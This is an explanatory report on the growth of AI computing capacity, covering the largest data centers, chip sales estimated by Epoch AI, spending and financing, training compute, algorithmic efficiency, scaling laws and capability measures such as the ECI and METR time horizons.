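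At any precision, these ratings are theoretical maximums. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and Pilz and colleagues assume that a training run uses about 40 percent of the peak. For Colossus that would be 8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second instead of 2 × 10²⁰. The growth rate would be unaffected if that share stayed constant, but larger machines are harder to keep busy. If the share had fallen from 50 to 35 percent over six years, for example, useful capacity would have grown 2.4-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold.

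Ratings are less reliable for comparing different chips. AMD's MI300X has a higher rating than Nvidia's H100, but the analysis firm SemiAnalysis judged it less useful for large training runs because its software was less mature. Nvidia's H20 has a seventh of the H100's rated speed but can match it in some tasks that involve running trained models, because those tasks depend more on how fast a chip reads its memory.

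### The record in 2026

In June 2026 Epoch AI reported that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. That is faster than the 2.5-fold a year in the earlier study, but growth may not have sped up. Epoch AI followed only the record holder, measured capacity in 8-bit arithmetic, and had about ten data points. When it varied those points within their margins of error, annual growth ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold, which includes the earlier rate.

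Epoch AI's research page *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months for the power record. Since total capacity doubled every seven months, capacity per watt must have doubled about every 23 months (1/7 − 1/10 ≈ 1/23), or grown 43 percent a year. This agrees with Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which puts the improvement in AI hardware at roughly 40 percent a year. In logarithmic terms, power accounted for about 70 percent of the growth in capacity, as it had between 2019 and 2025.

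According to Epoch AI's database, the largest site at the end of November 2026 was Colossus 2, which SpaceXAI built in Memphis. "IT power" here means the power capacity for the computing equipment. It excludes cooling and other overhead, which add 20 to 50 percent.

| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
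| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |

Colossus 2 has 7.4 times the capacity that Colossus had 21 months earlier and about 4.4 times the IT power. Capacity per watt therefore rose by a factor of 1.7, or 34 percent a year, the same rate that Pilz and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025. New Carlisle needs more power than Abilene for less capacity because Amazon's Trainium chips, which it uses, have a lower rated speed per watt than Nvidia's newest chips.

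Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) records that the Abilene site gained 100,800 of Nvidia's B300 chips on November 1, which added 255,000 H100-equivalents of capacity, or about 2.5 per chip. If the chips in Colossus 2 are equally fast, it has about 590,000 of them. It would then have 2.9 times as many chips as Colossus, each 2.5 times as fast, so the number and speed of chips would again contribute almost equally to its advantage.

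### Plans for 2028 and the projection for 2030

Pilz and colleagues extended their trends from Colossus to June 2030. They projected a machine with two million chips and $200 billion of hardware that would need 9 gigawatts (GW) of power. Its capacity of 2 × 10²² operations per second would equal that of 20 million H100s.

| | Projected for the largest machine | Largest site, according to Epoch AI |
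|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 500,000 H100s, 0.6 GW | 760,000 H100s (Prometheus, late May) |
| June 2027 | 1 million H100s, 1 GW | 1.5 million H100s, 1.2 GW (Colossus 2, already in November 2026) |
| June 2028 | 3 million H100s, 2 GW | 3.7 million H100s (Meta's Hyperion, planned); 2.3 GW (Fairwater Wisconsin, planned) |
| June 2030 | 20 million H100s, 9 GW | no plan of this size among the sites it tracks |

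So far, the largest sites are ahead of the projection. Epoch AI's gigawatt figures exclude cooling, so they understate the lead in power. Spending is harder to compare. Epoch AI estimates Abilene's capital cost at $31 billion. Subtracting the roughly $10 billion that Pilz and colleagues would allow for a building of that size leaves $21 billion for hardware. On their trends, a leading machine in November 2026 would cost about $22 billion and have almost exactly Abilene's capacity.

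The next steps are less certain. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and then Hyperion would bring the record back towards its trend. In October it cut its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.7 to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The expected number of chips rose from about 325,000 to 399,000, but half are now expected to be B300s instead of Nvidia's faster successor, Rubin. That leaves Hyperion, due at the start of 2028, but even at its planned 3.7 million H100-equivalents it would be about 30 percent below the seven-month doubling trend, though still above the projection of Pilz and colleagues.

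For a machine with two million chips to reach 20 million H100-equivalents, each chip would have to match ten H100s. That is four times the speed of the chips now going into Abilene. Chip speed would have to grow about 47 percent a year to get there, a rate Nvidia and its competitors have achieved before. Pilz and colleagues also considered two million chips feasible, since even under their most pessimistic assumptions one machine would need about a quarter of a year's chip production.

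### Power, construction time and training across several sites

Power is the weakest part of the projection. No industrial facility needs as much as the projected 9 GW, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. Pilz and colleagues expected trouble with permits, equipment supplies and local opposition. The largest final capacity listed in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Fairwater Wisconsin's 2.3 GW of IT power in 2028, perhaps 2.7 GW with cooling. To reach 9 GW, the record would have to more than triple in the following two years.

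If a site can't get more power, its owner can still raise capacity by installing more efficient chips. But efficiency improves by 34 percent a year, so capacity would double every 28 months instead of every nine. A power shortage would remove most of the growth, even if chip designers kept improving efficiency at that pace and buyers could afford any number of chips.

Some developers plan to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that the largest proposals are for campuses of several gigawatts with their own off-grid power supply. Epoch AI warns that future sites are more likely to open late than early.

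The largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years, according to Epoch AI. Its record of Colossus 2 begins in February 2025 with no working chips. The site had 280,000 H100-equivalents by that October and passed 1 GW of IT power in November 2026, after 21 months. Because owners open a site in stages, they can use the first buildings while they wait for power and chips for the rest. At this pace, work on a record site for mid-2030 might not start until 2028, so the lack of a 9 GW plan today doesn't rule out a site of that size.

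Companies can also divide a training run among several sites, none of which needs 9 GW. In the simplest method, every site keeps a copy of the model and processes its own share of the training examples. After each step, the sites exchange and average the changes they have calculated. If the model has a trillion adjustable numbers and each change takes 16 bits, a link carrying 10 trillion bits per second would transfer the changes in 1.6 seconds. If each step takes 20 seconds of calculation, the exchange adds 8 percent to the running time, though engineers can avoid some of that delay by overlapping the exchange with the calculation. Distance matters less, since light crosses 1,000 kilometers of fiber in about 5 milliseconds.

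Adding sites in this way lets developers process more examples in each training step, but the steps don't finish any sooner. It helps only as long as using more examples per step makes training more effective.

It is unclear how far companies have taken training across sites. Pilz and colleagues cite reports that Google trained Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several machines. In June 2026 Epoch AI still described clusters that link several campuses as uncommon and demonstrated only below the largest scale. It also points out that a company may divide one site among many jobs, so the largest site is not necessarily the largest training machine. Pilz and colleagues expect that if training across sites becomes routine, a company's total computing capacity will be a better guide to what it can train than the size of its largest machine.

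## The world's stock of AI chips since 2022

The five largest AI sites together had about 4.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of November 2026. Chipmakers had sold about four times that capacity by the end of 2025, roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. For chips in general, company accounts give more information about money than about the number of chips sold, so it is natural to treat growth in the world's computing capacity as growth in price-performance multiplied by growth in spending.

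### How Epoch AI estimates chip sales

Chipmakers rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI uses Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware to estimate how many it sold. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the institute divides that revenue among chip models using Nvidia's comments to investors, then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price per chip.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. The two errors partly cancel. If each Blackwell chip is counted as about 2.5 H100s, the model's total capacity is about 7 percent below the total from Huang's figures.

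The other estimates are weaker. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's revenue, and the price of a TPU from the cost of its parts plus Broadcom's profit margin. Its estimates for Amazon's chips rely mainly on a number Amazon disclosed, and those for Huawei's on outside analysts. The revisions listed in Epoch AI's *Changelog* suggest how large the errors could be. In March 2026 it cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million. In January it had raised its estimate of TPU capacity by 36 percent but the number of TPUs by only 5 percent, because it now thought Google had switched to faster models sooner.

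To convert chips into H100-equivalents, Epoch AI divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's and multiplies by the number sold. Google's TPU v7 is rated about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Most of the resulting estimates have 90 percent intervals that run from about two-thirds of the estimate to about 1.5 times it.

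The count leaves out chips from several smaller makers, including Groq and Cerebras, and those that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves. It also measures sales rather than working chips. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025.

### A 40-fold increase in under three years

Epoch AI has published what buyers spent on each type of chip in every quarter from 2023 to 2025, along with each type's performance per dollar. All amounts are in 2025 dollars, and an H100 at its 2025 price has a performance per dollar of 1. Multiplying the two numbers for each type and adding up the results gives the capacity sold. In the first quarter of 2023, buyers spent $0.76 billion on the A100, $1.83 billion on the H100 and $1.19 billion on other chips:

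(0.76 × 0.63) + (1.83 × 0.80) + (1.19 × 1.28) ≈ 3.5

The $3.8 billion they spent therefore bought as much capacity as $3.5 billion of H100s at the 2025 price, an average performance per dollar of 0.92. In the last quarter of 2025, spending was $60 billion and average performance per dollar was 2.32, so the capacity sold equaled about $140 billion of H100s at that price, 40 times as much as in the earlier quarter.

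| | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in capacity sold | Spending's share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 to Q4 2023 | 4.1-fold | 0.98-fold | 4.0-fold | all |
| Q4 2023 to Q4 2024 | 2.5-fold | 1.4-fold | 3.6-fold | 71% |
| Q4 2024 to Q4 2025 | 1.6-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold | 43% |
| Whole period | 16-fold | 2.5-fold | 40-fold | 75% |

The last column compares logarithmic growth rates. Higher spending accounted for most of the growth overall, but in 2025 better chips contributed more.

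Spending quadrupled during 2023 while a dollar bought slightly less computing than before, so cheaper computing did not set off the boom. Buyers wanted chips after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and H100s were reportedly scarce that year, which would have kept prices high. By the time price-performance improved, spending was growing more slowly. Three years of data are too few to rule out a delayed effect, in which cheaper computing in 2025 encouraged the larger budgets of 2026.

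An older Epoch AI table lists unit sales for Nvidia and Google back to early 2023. Between the first quarter of that year and the third quarter of 2025, their combined sales rose from about 320,000 chips to 1.8 million, and the speed of the average chip rose from 0.36 to 1.75 H100-equivalents. The number of chips accounts for 53 percent of the growth in computing capacity sold and speed for 47 percent, close to the even split that Pilz and colleagues found in the largest machines. Spending accounts for a larger share of the growth than the number of chips does because faster chips cost more, as they do in those machines.

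### Why price-performance rose in steps

A chip's design is fixed once it goes on sale, so its performance per dollar can improve only if its price falls. The H100's performance per dollar rose from 0.80 to 1.00 in three years, as its estimated price fell from $30,000 to $26,000 and inflation reduced the value of the dollar. Larger gains came when buyers switched to a new generation. Blackwell chips accounted for 20 percent of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and 79 percent a year later. Over that year, average performance per dollar rose from 1.29 to 2.32.

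The earlier switch from the A100 to the H100 should have produced a step too, but other changes hid it. The share of spending that went to "other" chips fell from 31 percent in early 2023 to 13 percent by the end of that year. These were Google's TPUs and the versions of the A100 and H100 that Nvidia made for China, and on average they offered more performance per dollar than the standard A100 and H100. In 2024 a tenth of spending went to the H20, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American export rules for China. It had about a third of the H100's performance per dollar.

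Epoch AI assigns most chips a single price for their whole time on the market. This leaves out any later discounts and makes the flat stretches look flatter than they were.

The measure also multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each number, which raises the score of Nvidia's GB300 because its 4-bit arithmetic is very fast. In 8-bit arithmetic, the older table lists the B300 at the same speed as the B200, but at a price of $43,000 instead of $37,000. Epoch AI estimates that the B300's additional memory alone would raise the price by about $6,000. For a buyer who runs models in 8-bit arithmetic, performance per dollar rose about 2.1-fold over the three years instead of 2.5-fold. Capacity sold, also measured with 8-bit speeds throughout, rose about 33-fold.

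Profit margins also affect how much computing a dollar buys. Google's TPU v6e had a performance per dollar of 5.9 at the end of 2025, compared with 2.3 for Nvidia's GB300. But Epoch AI prices TPUs at what Google pays its suppliers, and Nvidia's chips at what customers pay Nvidia. It estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, a fraction of its selling price. If competitors forced Nvidia to accept lower margins, or buyers designed more of their own chips, the average dollar would buy more computing even without advances in engineering.

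### Sixfold, 3.3-fold and 2.5-fold growth

Epoch AI has published several growth rates for new capacity, which differ mainly because they cover different years. Its older trend, fitted to quarterly sales since 2022, was 3.3-fold a year, with a 90 percent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Its October 2026 analysis, by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, found growth of about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. One year of sixfold growth and two years at 2.5-fold multiply sales by 37.5, which averages 3.35-fold a year, close to the older trend.

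The older fit also includes the months before the surge, when Nvidia's quarterly sales of AI capacity rose only 8 percent between the second and fourth quarters of 2022. The data on AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin only in 2024, which may have raised the fitted rate a little. Epoch AI thinks the effect is minimal, but in its table those three companies supplied a quarter of the capacity sold in the first quarter of 2024, so adding them looks like a sudden jump in sales.

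It is harder to tell whether growth has now fallen below 2.5-fold a year, partly because the latest data come from a transition between chip generations. Nvidia had recently begun shipping Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, but had recorded no revenue from it by the end of its fiscal quarter in July. If sales in the last quarter of a two-and-a-half-year series were 20 percent below trend because buyers were waiting for Rubin, growth measured from the first quarter to the last would drop from 2.5-fold to 2.3-fold a year. The first full quarters of Rubin sales will be a better test.

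### OpenAI and Broadcom

OpenAI is the only leading AI developer that has published its power capacity over several years. Epoch AI reports about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. It estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew 17-fold over those two years, from 103,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Power grew 9.5-fold, so computing capacity per watt rose about 1.8-fold, or roughly 1.3-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, additional power accounts for 80 percent of the growth in computing capacity.

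The improvement per watt is close to the 1.34-fold a year that Pilz and colleagues found, but it does not confirm their result. According to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Epoch AI calculated OpenAI's capacity from its power, assuming that each year's new megawatts ran the mix of chips Nvidia was selling around that time. The improvement therefore reflects the chips Nvidia was selling, not measurements inside OpenAI's data centers.

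OpenAI's capacity grew 4.5-fold in 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled. OpenAI rents nearly all its chips, so it can grow faster than the world's stock by renting a larger share of it. It can't do this for very long, because it already had about 11 percent of the estimated 16 million H100-equivalents in operation. If both growth rates continued, it would need every AI chip in the world in about five and a half years.

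For Broadcom's TPU shipments, how much of the growth in capacity comes from more chips rather than faster ones can depend heavily on the period. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, units rose about 65 percent and capacity doubled in the third quarter of 2026. The larger number of chips supplied about 70 percent of that quarter's growth in capacity.

Over the full year, almost all of the growth came from faster chips. In the older sales table, Google bought about 780,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2025, nearly as many as Broadcom shipped a year later. But those chips averaged about one H100-equivalent each, compared with 2.5 in 2026. Most were v6e chips, which cost Google about $4,100 each. The v7 is 2.5 times as fast but costs about $11,700, or 2.9 times as much, so by this measure a dollar spent on v7s bought slightly less computing.

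The average of 2.5 exceeds even the v7's rating, so faster models had probably begun to arrive. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom began production shipments of the next model, the TPU 8i, during its third quarter.

### Whether spending can keep growing

For new capacity to keep growing 2.5-fold a year while price-performance improves 49 percent a year, spending on chips must rise 68 percent a year (2.5 / 1.49 ≈ 1.68). Buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025. The table projects that spending forward at this rate and at the faster rate required if price-performance improved only 6 percent a year, as it did from 2023 to mid-2024.

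| Required spending on chips, in 2025 dollars | Price-performance up 49% a year | Price-performance up 6% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $330 billion | $460 billion |
| 2027 | $550 billion | $1.1 trillion |
| 2028 | $930 billion | $2.6 trillion |

These amounts exclude servers, networks and buildings. Understanding AI reports that analysts expect Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft to invest well over $1 trillion in 2027, which must cover those items as well as chips. The first column looks affordable for that year, but the second far exceeds what anyone has planned to invest. Continued growth at the recent pace therefore depends on Rubin and its competitors delivering another large improvement in price-performance.

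In 2026, the five companies doubled their investment, and American imports of large computers, the customs category that includes most AI chips, rose from an annual rate of $200 billion to more than $500 billion. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing that year, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

Until recently, the large technology companies could pay for chips out of their profits, but the money now comes from different sources. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined investment of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would overtake their cash flow from operations in the third quarter. By November, each of them except Microsoft was investing more than its operations brought in, which Google had not done before in its 22 years as a public company. AI companies had also sold or priced more than $300 billion of shares during the year.

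Other deals bring in private lenders. Broadcom is working with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to supply more than 20 gigawatts of computing to OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The first $35 billion went towards a one-gigawatt project for Anthropic. At that cost per gigawatt, the whole program would need $700 billion.

Funding from outside investors can disappear faster than a company's own profits. OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion in its latest funding round but raised $11 billion. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues write in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the railroad, electrification and dot-com booms all led to downturns in which companies that had overspent went out of business.

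The best reason to expect more investment is that AI revenue is growing faster than investment. Revenue reached an annual rate of $345 billion in October 2026, 4.2 times that of a year earlier. That is 38 percent of the five companies' investment, which was running at $920 billion a year. If revenue continued to grow 4.2-fold a year and investment 2.2-fold, revenue would match investment in about 18 months. Revenue would have to exceed investment to make it profitable, because AI companies also pay for staff and electricity. Much of the recent growth came from existing customers spending more. Among businesses that use the payments company Ramp, the share paying for Anthropic's services has barely risen since July.

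### Chip supply and lead times

More money buys more computing only if factories can make more chips. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, the bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into one unit. Manufacturers could make enough processors. When supply is short, buyers bid up prices, so some of the growth in spending goes to higher prices instead of more computing. Spending and price-performance are then no longer independent, and multiplying separate forecasts of the two will overstate future capacity.

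Some of the early growth in AI chips can't be repeated. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that before ChatGPT, manufacturers were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for games, and could switch factories from one chip design to another. AI chip output could therefore grow by taking over existing production. Nvidia's sales of the H100 rose from 57,000 to 422,000 a quarter within 2023. Once AI chips use most of the suitable capacity, further growth requires new factories. The essay's claim that AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022 is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's data, since even 3.3-fold growth a year would give only about a 175-fold increase by May 2026.

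Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* forecasts how this kind of delay would affect the computing stock of a leading AI company. It assumes that each further tenfold increase in the stock adds a year to the lead time, the wait between deciding to invest and having working chips. At 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes about two and a half years. If each one took a year longer, growth would slow to about 1.9-fold a year. The result depends heavily on the assumed delay, and with six months instead of a year, growth would be 2.1-fold. Companies could delay the effect on their largest training runs by a year or two if they gave those runs a bigger share of their chips.

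The philosopher Toby Ord also expects growth to slow soon. A 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute gives his forecast as "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

The world's stock of AI computing power could still increase greatly even if its growth clearly slowed. Satariano and colleagues project from Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time that the world will have about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028, up from 20 million. The doubling time describes computing power, so the 200 million are better read as H100-equivalents, and the number of physical chips will grow less than tenfold if chips keep getting faster. Chipmakers added about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025. If growth in yearly additions slowed to a doubling each year, the total would still pass 200 million by the end of 2028. If additions grew 2.5-fold each year, it would reach about 345 million.

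### Retirement of old chips

None of these totals subtract chips that owners have switched off. Epoch AI thinks an AI chip probably lasts between three and six years. While sales grow 2.5-fold a year, chips more than four years old make up less than 3 percent of all the capacity ever sold, so whether they still work hardly affects the totals. Blackwell chips first shipped in late 2024 and made up half of the stock's peak capacity by mid-2026, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*.

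Retirements would matter more after a long slowdown in sales growth. If sales grew 1.5-fold a year, chips more than four years old would eventually make up 20 percent of the capacity ever sold, or 48 percent if sales grew 1.2-fold. Buyers would then spend more of each year's budget on replacing old capacity.

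## Frontier training runs and what the added compute has bought

One reason companies buy AI chips is to train new models. During training, the chips repeatedly adjust the billions of numbers that determine how a model behaves. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic in this process. It is a quantity in FLOP, whereas the capacity of a machine is a rate in FLOP/s, so training compute also depends on how long the run lasts:

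training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved × duration

For example, if xAI had run all 200,000 chips in Colossus for 90 days at 40 percent of their rated speed, the training compute would have been

200,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models, the most advanced of their time, has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. No public estimate of training compute exists for the closed frontier models of 2026, whose developers keep such details secret. The fivefold rate is therefore based on earlier models, and outsiders can't check whether it still holds.

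### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

Epoch AI has divided the growth among the factors, using models that were among the ten largest when they appeared.

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 | 40% |
| Duration | 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |

Multiplying the three rates gives growth of 3.6-fold a year, but training compute in the same dataset grew 4.2-fold a year. The figures differ because Epoch AI lacks data on some of the factors for some models. Among models with data on all three, the product of the factors grew 4.3-fold a year. That is still less than fivefold because the analysis covers frontier models of every kind since 2018, and Epoch AI had found earlier that training compute grew faster for language models than for other models.

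The share of peak speed rose only about 1.1-fold a year, and Epoch AI had estimates of it for just 22 models. Epoch AI left this factor out when it divided the growth among its causes, and including it would have explained about 7 percent of the growth.

Training compute has grown faster than the capacity of the largest machines, mostly because training runs have become longer. Capacity grew about 2.5-fold a year and run length grew 1.53-fold, which together account for about 3.8-fold annual growth in training compute.

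### Why runs cannot keep getting longer

A developer who wants the best possible model by a given date has to decide when to start training. Starting later leaves less time but allows better chips and training methods. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) concluded in *The longest training run* that runs that started later would outperform runs longer than 14 to 15 months.

To calculate the limit on how long a training run should last, suppose the run keeps the chips and methods it started with, while improvements in both raise the value of a day's training at a logarithmic rate *g* per year. The training achieved by a run of T years that ends on a fixed date is then proportional to T × exp(−gT), which is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI now assumes that methods improve threefold a year and that the price-performance of chips improves 1.35-fold. That makes *g* equal to ln 3 + ln 1.35, or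 1.40, and the best duration 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

By the same formula, a two-year run would achieve less than half as much as an 8.6-month run, despite using the chips for almost three times as long. A 12-month run would achieve only about 6 percent less, so developers could go somewhat past the limit without losing much.

Training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that rate they would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. To make up the difference with chips alone, developers would have to increase the number of chips about 2.4-fold a year instead of 1.7-fold.

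### Better algorithms

Developers also learn to train equally good models with less compute, for example by improving the model's design or its training data. These gains in algorithmic efficiency multiply the effect of added compute. If developers use five times as much compute and need only a third as much for a given result, the effect is equivalent to a 15-fold increase in compute.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year. They started from

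capability = k ln F + b

where F is training compute, *k* is what additional compute contributes, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes within each of three families from Meta, since models within a family share the same training methods. The average was 0.168. They then attributed whatever progress compute did not explain to algorithms, which came to 0.297 units of capability a year. The equivalent saving in compute is exp(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold.

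Ho and colleagues' estimates range from no improvement to 50-fold a year, mainly because *k* differs among the three model families. Additional compute helps the LLaMA 2 models a lot, so algorithms account for less of the improvement, and the estimate is fourfold. Compute helps the LLaMA 3.1 models less, and the estimate is 20-fold. They are suspicious of the higher figure but found no strong reason to discard it.

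The estimate also depends on the choice of models. It is sixfold for the most capable models at each date and ninefold for those that did the most with their compute. The threefold rate in Epoch AI's calculation of run length has an interval of two- to sixfold. Better algorithms may also save more in large runs than in small ones, in which case no single rate would be right. With central estimates of three- to sixfold, the combined gains from compute and algorithms were equivalent to increasing compute 15- to 30-fold a year.

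Faster algorithmic progress also shortens the best run. At sixfold a year, the limit would be less than six months.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law describes how a model's error falls as developers add compute. The error here measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, and in the best-known version it follows a power law:

error ∝ (training compute)^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11 percent, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Halving the error takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. If compute grew fivefold a year, developers would reach that level in about eight and a half years.

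The exponent comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind replaced it in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They found that OpenAI's recipe made models too large for the amount of training text, and that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion. Their formula also includes a minimum error that no amount of compute can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. By their fitted exponents, ten times the compute cuts the error above that minimum by about 30 percent. The total error falls much less, because the minimum makes up most of a large model's remaining error.

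Neither law says what a model can do with its better predictions. For that, researchers have to test the models.

### Why one measure looks linear and another exponential

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model. As Epoch AI explains, the expected score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability *c*, the benchmark's difficulty *d* and a slope *a*, which is higher if the benchmark separates similar models sharply:

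expected score = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(c − d)])

Epoch AI estimates all of these values together, so it can compare models that never took the same test. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI chose them so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their ability by how long the tasks they can complete take human experts. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR pays experts to complete software tasks and records their times. Each AI model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, and the model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50 percent.

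The horizon therefore measures difficulty rather than how long the model works, and models usually finish several times faster than people. Each task also has to be one connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour math problems count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

The table combines ECI scores from Epoch AI with time horizons from Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

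| Model | Release | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155 | 12 hours |

In three years, the ECI rose by 29 points and the horizon grew 180-fold. Since September 2024, the highest ECI score has risen in a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and more recent estimates put the doubling time close to four months.

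The two measures differ in shape because the ECI is already a kind of logarithm. Its formula sets the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) equal to exp[a(c − d)], where a is the benchmark's slope, so each point multiplies the odds on a given benchmark by a fixed factor. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a gain of 14 points multiplies the odds by 19, which lifts a score of 20 percent to 82 percent. On WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08, the same gain only triples the odds.

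Ho and colleagues found that each fixed increase in capability multiplies the time horizon by a fixed factor. According to Epoch AI, a doubling of the horizon corresponded to about 5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) when it launched the index. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which agrees well with METR's measurements. The horizon forms a nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis.

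The formula for capability explains why the line is straight. If F grows fivefold a year, k ln F rises by the same 0.27 units every year. Adding 0.30 for better algorithms gives 0.57, close to the 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues measured at the frontier. (The agreement is partly built in, since they calculated the algorithms' contribution as the remainder.)

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on each measure. On both measures, the best fit was two straight lines, with a steeper one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Several curves that keep bending upward fit nearly as well. For the horizon, one of these would mean double exponential growth, as in Kurzweil's model. There are too few data points to rule this out, but the data don't require it.

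### Poor returns or growing value

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), Thompson, Ge and Manso studied chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. They found that computing power explained between 49 and 94 percent of the improvement in these fields, but that each further equal improvement required multiplying the computing power again. Toby Ord argues in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that AI's scaling laws also show very poor returns, and that progress has looked fast because companies increased their resources so quickly.

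If training costs grow 3.5-fold a year while the ECI rises by 14 points, each 14-point gain costs 3.5 times as much as the last. At that rate, a company that starts with a $1 billion training run would need to spend about $150 billion on a run four years later. Companies can't increase spending this fast for long, and progress will slow when they stop. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that improvements in algorithms alone would sustain about half the current pace, though their range runs from a fifth to nearly all of it. Chipmakers faced a similar problem when they had to keep expanding research to maintain Moore's law.

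The opposite view is that equal steps on the ECI become more valuable as models improve. Epoch AI intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but says equal gains need not matter equally for the things people care about. A gain of about 5 points once took models from four-minute tasks to eight-minute ones, which saved a programmer little. If the relationship holds, the same gain later takes models from one-week tasks to two-week ones, and a company can give them a whole project.

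A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose a task has many steps, and one mistake ruins it. If the model makes a mistake on 1 percent of steps, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 0.5 percent, the number of steps rises to 138, and at 0.25 percent, to 277. Each halving of the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps, so steady percentage reductions in error produce exponential growth in task length.

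But the scaling law alone can't account for what METR measured. Under the 2020 law, five times as much compute cuts prediction error by 8 percent, which in this simple model would lengthen the tasks models can complete by about 8 percent a year. A horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold a year. Either better algorithms and training on problems with checkable answers must have reduced mistakes much faster than the law implies, or models must have learned to correct their mistakes.

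These views are compatible, since one concerns the cost of each step and the other its value. Which is the better guide to the future depends on whether value grows faster than cost, and benchmarks alone can't show that.

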